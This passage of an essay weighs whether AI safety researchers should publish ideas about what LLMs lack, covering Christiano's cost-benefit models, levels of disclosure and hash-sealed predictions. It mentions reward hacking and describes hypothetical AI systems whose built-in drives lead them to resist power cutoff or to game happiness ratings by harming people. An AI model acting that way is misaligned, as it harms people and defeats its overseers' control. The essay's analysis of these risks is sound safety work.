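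He thought developers who underestimate their own systems won't guard them properly, and may wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond to what AI can do. The people pushing progress fastest already know the models well from daily work, so publication mostly informs everyone else. He doubted that understanding the models' weaknesses had sped up progress much. For example, several people independently discovered chain-of-thought reasoning within two months of GPT-3's release. He credited most recent progress to scale and efficiency. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times the harms.

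Christiano also argued that if companies neglect LLM agents now, they will find the easy improvements later, all at once and with stronger models. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day now through better agents would slow it by half a day later, once those improvements were used up. He also guessed that a later day is worth about twice as much as a present one, because more people will be working on the risks and they will have more relevant systems to study. On these guesses, the half day regained makes up for the day lost. He considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days regained to be reasonable, which gives a range from a net loss of one present day to a net gain of 0.8.

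The argument easily covers levels 1 and 2 when they concern existing LLMs, and at least some of level 3. It doesn't cover a remedy that would replace LLMs, and one of Christiano's reasons counts against publishing one. He considered LLM agents unusually safe because they work through steps that people can read, and he was more worried about systems whose training optimises the whole process for results. Byrnes's brain-like AGI would give up that advantage. There might also be no chance to regain the time lost by publishing. One commenter noted that Christiano's argument depends on the next big jump in ability not being fatal, and Byrnes expects that a very small amount of research could produce such a jump.

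Christiano was also writing when LLM agents barely worked. He thought they might become as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success without doing what its designers wanted. Anyone relying on his argument in 2026 needs to check that expectation against how today's agents behave.

### When a community can't discuss its own subject

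Some LessWrong users think the forum's caution damages its reasoning. A person who avoids a dangerous idea must also avoid anything close to it, so she takes detours or drops the line of thought altogether. Since AI topics are connected, the resulting mistakes spread to discussions that seem to have nothing to do with capability research. People even avoid mentioning published papers that they think made a big advance. A group trying to forecast AGI can't combine its members' knowledge if nobody will say which ingredients are missing. (The user who made this argument still wouldn't publish the design of an AGI.)

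One commenter on Christiano's post wrote that some safety researchers had expected programs like AutoGPT to appear soon, but many others were caught off guard. The commenter suspected that secrecy could cause more such surprises, but still favoured keeping most existing restrictions.

Defenders of restraint have a good answer: slower safety research is worth accepting if silence slows capability research even more. Whether it does depends on the kind of research. Christiano once proposed a rough model, which *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* quotes. It implies that

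cost of safety research ÷ its benefit = A × B × C

where

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers;
- B is how much their work speeds up AI, as a share of what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly;
- C is how many months of safety progress it takes to make up for AI arriving one month sooner.

He suggested 1% to 10% for A, 10% for B and 10 for C, which puts the harm at 1% to 10% of the benefit. With A at 10% and C at 10, the harm exceeds the benefit only if B is above 100%, that is, if safety research speeds up AI more than ordinary capability research would.

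These values are for safety research as a whole. Working out why LLMs can't build up new concepts is much closer to capability research than testing whether they lie, so B for that work should be well above 10%. If the researcher has found the one idea still missing for AGI, B could be far above 100%. The argument against self-censorship is therefore strong for most of what safety researchers discuss and weakest for the ideas Byrnes withholds.

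### What each level of detail offers

At level 1, a researcher says that LLMs won't reach AGI. Her colleagues learn that she is preparing for a successor to LLMs, and officials learn that someone can doubt LLMs and still fear AGI. A developer can do almost nothing with this statement, and many like it are already public.

At level 2, she names the missing ability. Safety researchers can then list the methods that may stop working, as they have done for continual learning. Naming the ability also gives developers a target, but they already know about continual learning. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, researchers often put it first when asked what AGI still needs. Safety researchers have heard this too, so repeating it helps them less.

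Explaining the cause, at level 3, could help safety researchers predict what form the successor will take. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, learning stored as text is much easier to oversee than learning stored in weights, because people can read and delete the text. If Byrnes is right that notes will never be enough, safety researchers should prepare for learning stored in weights. But a developer who believes him can stop trying to improve the notes. Several competing explanations are already public, and a trusted researcher could add to the public record just by endorsing one.

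A type of remedy, at level 4, lets people look for dangers before anyone builds the system. LeCun's design is again an example. The fixed part of its cost module works roughly like innate drives such as hunger and pain. Byrnes argued in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that these drives would set the machine against its owners. For instance, a robot driven to keep its battery full has a reason to stop people from cutting off its power.

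LeCun suggested adding social drives, such as pleasure at seeing people happy. Byrnes tried to work out how to build one. People would rate video frames for joy, praise and pain, and a network would learn to give the same ratings. But a robot could earn high ratings by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. It could also find strange videos that the network wrongly rates as showing happy people. Another post, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, replied with design changes that might solve these problems.

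This exchange couldn't have happened if LeCun had kept his design private. But he would have published it whatever safety researchers did, so the exchange gives them a reason to study public remedies and only a weak reason to publish their own. The remedies of LeCun, Marcus and Chollet are already public, but a safety researcher who publishes a secret one gives developers something new to build.

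With a tested method (level 5), safety researchers can experiment on a real system, for example by checking whether its safety training survives a month of new learning. Developers can also copy and improve the method. Working parts such as V-JEPA 2 and Titans are public, but nobody has published a complete method for building AGI.

### Ways of disclosing less

A researcher can argue that a method fails without suggesting how to fix it, as Byrnes did for continual learning. Leaving out the fix offers little protection if the explanation makes it obvious, and in his case commenters started proposing fixes. His criticism of LeCun's cost module was safer to publish, because showing that one part of the design would not make the machine kind does very little to help a developer make it more capable.

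She can also share the idea with a trusted group. Nate Soares of MIRI, who posts as So8res, would welcome a network of people from different organisations who study modern AI and promise not to let their insights advance capabilities. Such a group could catch errors that a lone researcher would miss. But every new member could leak the idea, and people who trust one another often share blind spots. Someone on LessWrong suggested that private groups accept ideas from strangers by email and require a working demonstration to keep out cranks. The drawback is that a stranger with a dangerous idea would have to turn a guess into a working method before anyone trustworthy looked at it.

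She could also delay publishing, but a fixed delay makes little sense unless something will change in the meantime. She could instead decide in advance to publish when somebody else does, as Byrnes intends to, or when safety researchers are ready to use the idea. But if she waits until a company has built the system, safety researchers lose the early warning that was the main reason to tell them.

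If her main worry is that nobody will believe she had the idea early, she can seal it with a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns any text into a short code. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters, and changing a single letter of the text gives a completely different code. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The procedure has four steps:

1. She writes down her prediction and adds a long random number.
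2. She calculates the hash of both together and posts it somewhere that records the date.
3. She keeps the prediction and the number without changing a character.
4. When she wants to reveal the prediction, she publishes both, and anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the one she posted.

Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a SHA-256 hash to the text, or to find a second text with the same hash. The random number stops people from guessing the text, because without it a developer could hash a million likely sentences in about a second and check for a match.

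A match proves that the text existed when she posted the hash. It doesn't prove that she thought of the idea first or that her reasoning was sound. She might also have sealed many predictions and revealed only the successful one. If each of 20 independent predictions has a 5% chance of coming true, the chance that at least one does is 64%. She can reduce this suspicion by listing all her sealed predictions in one place and promising to reveal every one, but she could still have posted others under another name.

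George's *Sealed Predictions* describes a website that addresses part of this problem. Users can't edit or delete a sealed claim, and the site reveals it automatically on a date they choose. That suits an election forecast better than a dangerous idea. The site first sends the text to a moderation service run by OpenAI, so a researcher who wanted to hide a remedy from AI developers would have to send it to one of them. She also couldn't cancel the reveal if the idea turned out to be more dangerous than she thought. If she instead calculated a hash on her own computer, she would never have to reveal the idea.

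Sealing the note protects her credit and eventually lets people check some of her forecasts. Until she opens it, the note doesn't help anyone choose a safety method or find a mistake in her theory.

### Two researchers decide

Ines thinks LLMs lack a world model, which is also LeCun's level 2 diagnosis. She can safely publish this view. If she only repeats his claim, the post adds almost no risk and almost no benefit, so her time may be better spent on something else. The post becomes worth writing if she adds a dated prediction or explains which safety tests would miss an AI that plans by imagining outcomes.

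Her answer should change if she has an unpublished experiment in which adding a world model produced a large improvement, because developers would learn much more from it than from the diagnosis. It should also change if the head of research at an AI company has asked her which of two projects to choose. Her claim would then be no more detailed than LeCun's, but far more likely to affect what the company builds.

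Tom has an untested idea for updating an LLM's weights during use without overwriting what it already knows. He has searched the literature and found nothing like it. He should keep the mechanism private for now, but he can still say in public that LLMs need continual learning and discuss what that would mean for safety. If he wants credit later, he can post a hash of a written description. He should also ask two or three trusted experts to look for a flaw, and avoid pasting the idea into a commercial chatbot.

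Several discoveries could change his mind:

- If he finds the same mechanism in a 2019 paper, he can discuss the paper's safety implications with much less worry. He should still hesitate to announce that it is the answer everyone has overlooked.
- If the experts show that it can't work, publishing it is unlikely to speed anything up, though an account of why it fails could save developers from trying it.
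- If a company is already building it, his silence protects very little, and safety researchers need to know soon. He can tell them what kind of system to expect without giving the company any missing details.
- If he tests it privately and it works, he has more reason to keep the method secret and more reason to show it to people who can study its dangers.
- If it would store what the model learns in a form people can read, it might make AI easier to oversee. Christiano's argument would then apply to it in part, and publishing might be worth some acceleration.

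He also needs to know how much computing power the method would need. If it needs an enormous data centre, only a few companies could use it, and governments would have some chance of supervising them. He should want much stronger evidence of a safety benefit before publishing a method that would run on a gaming graphics card.
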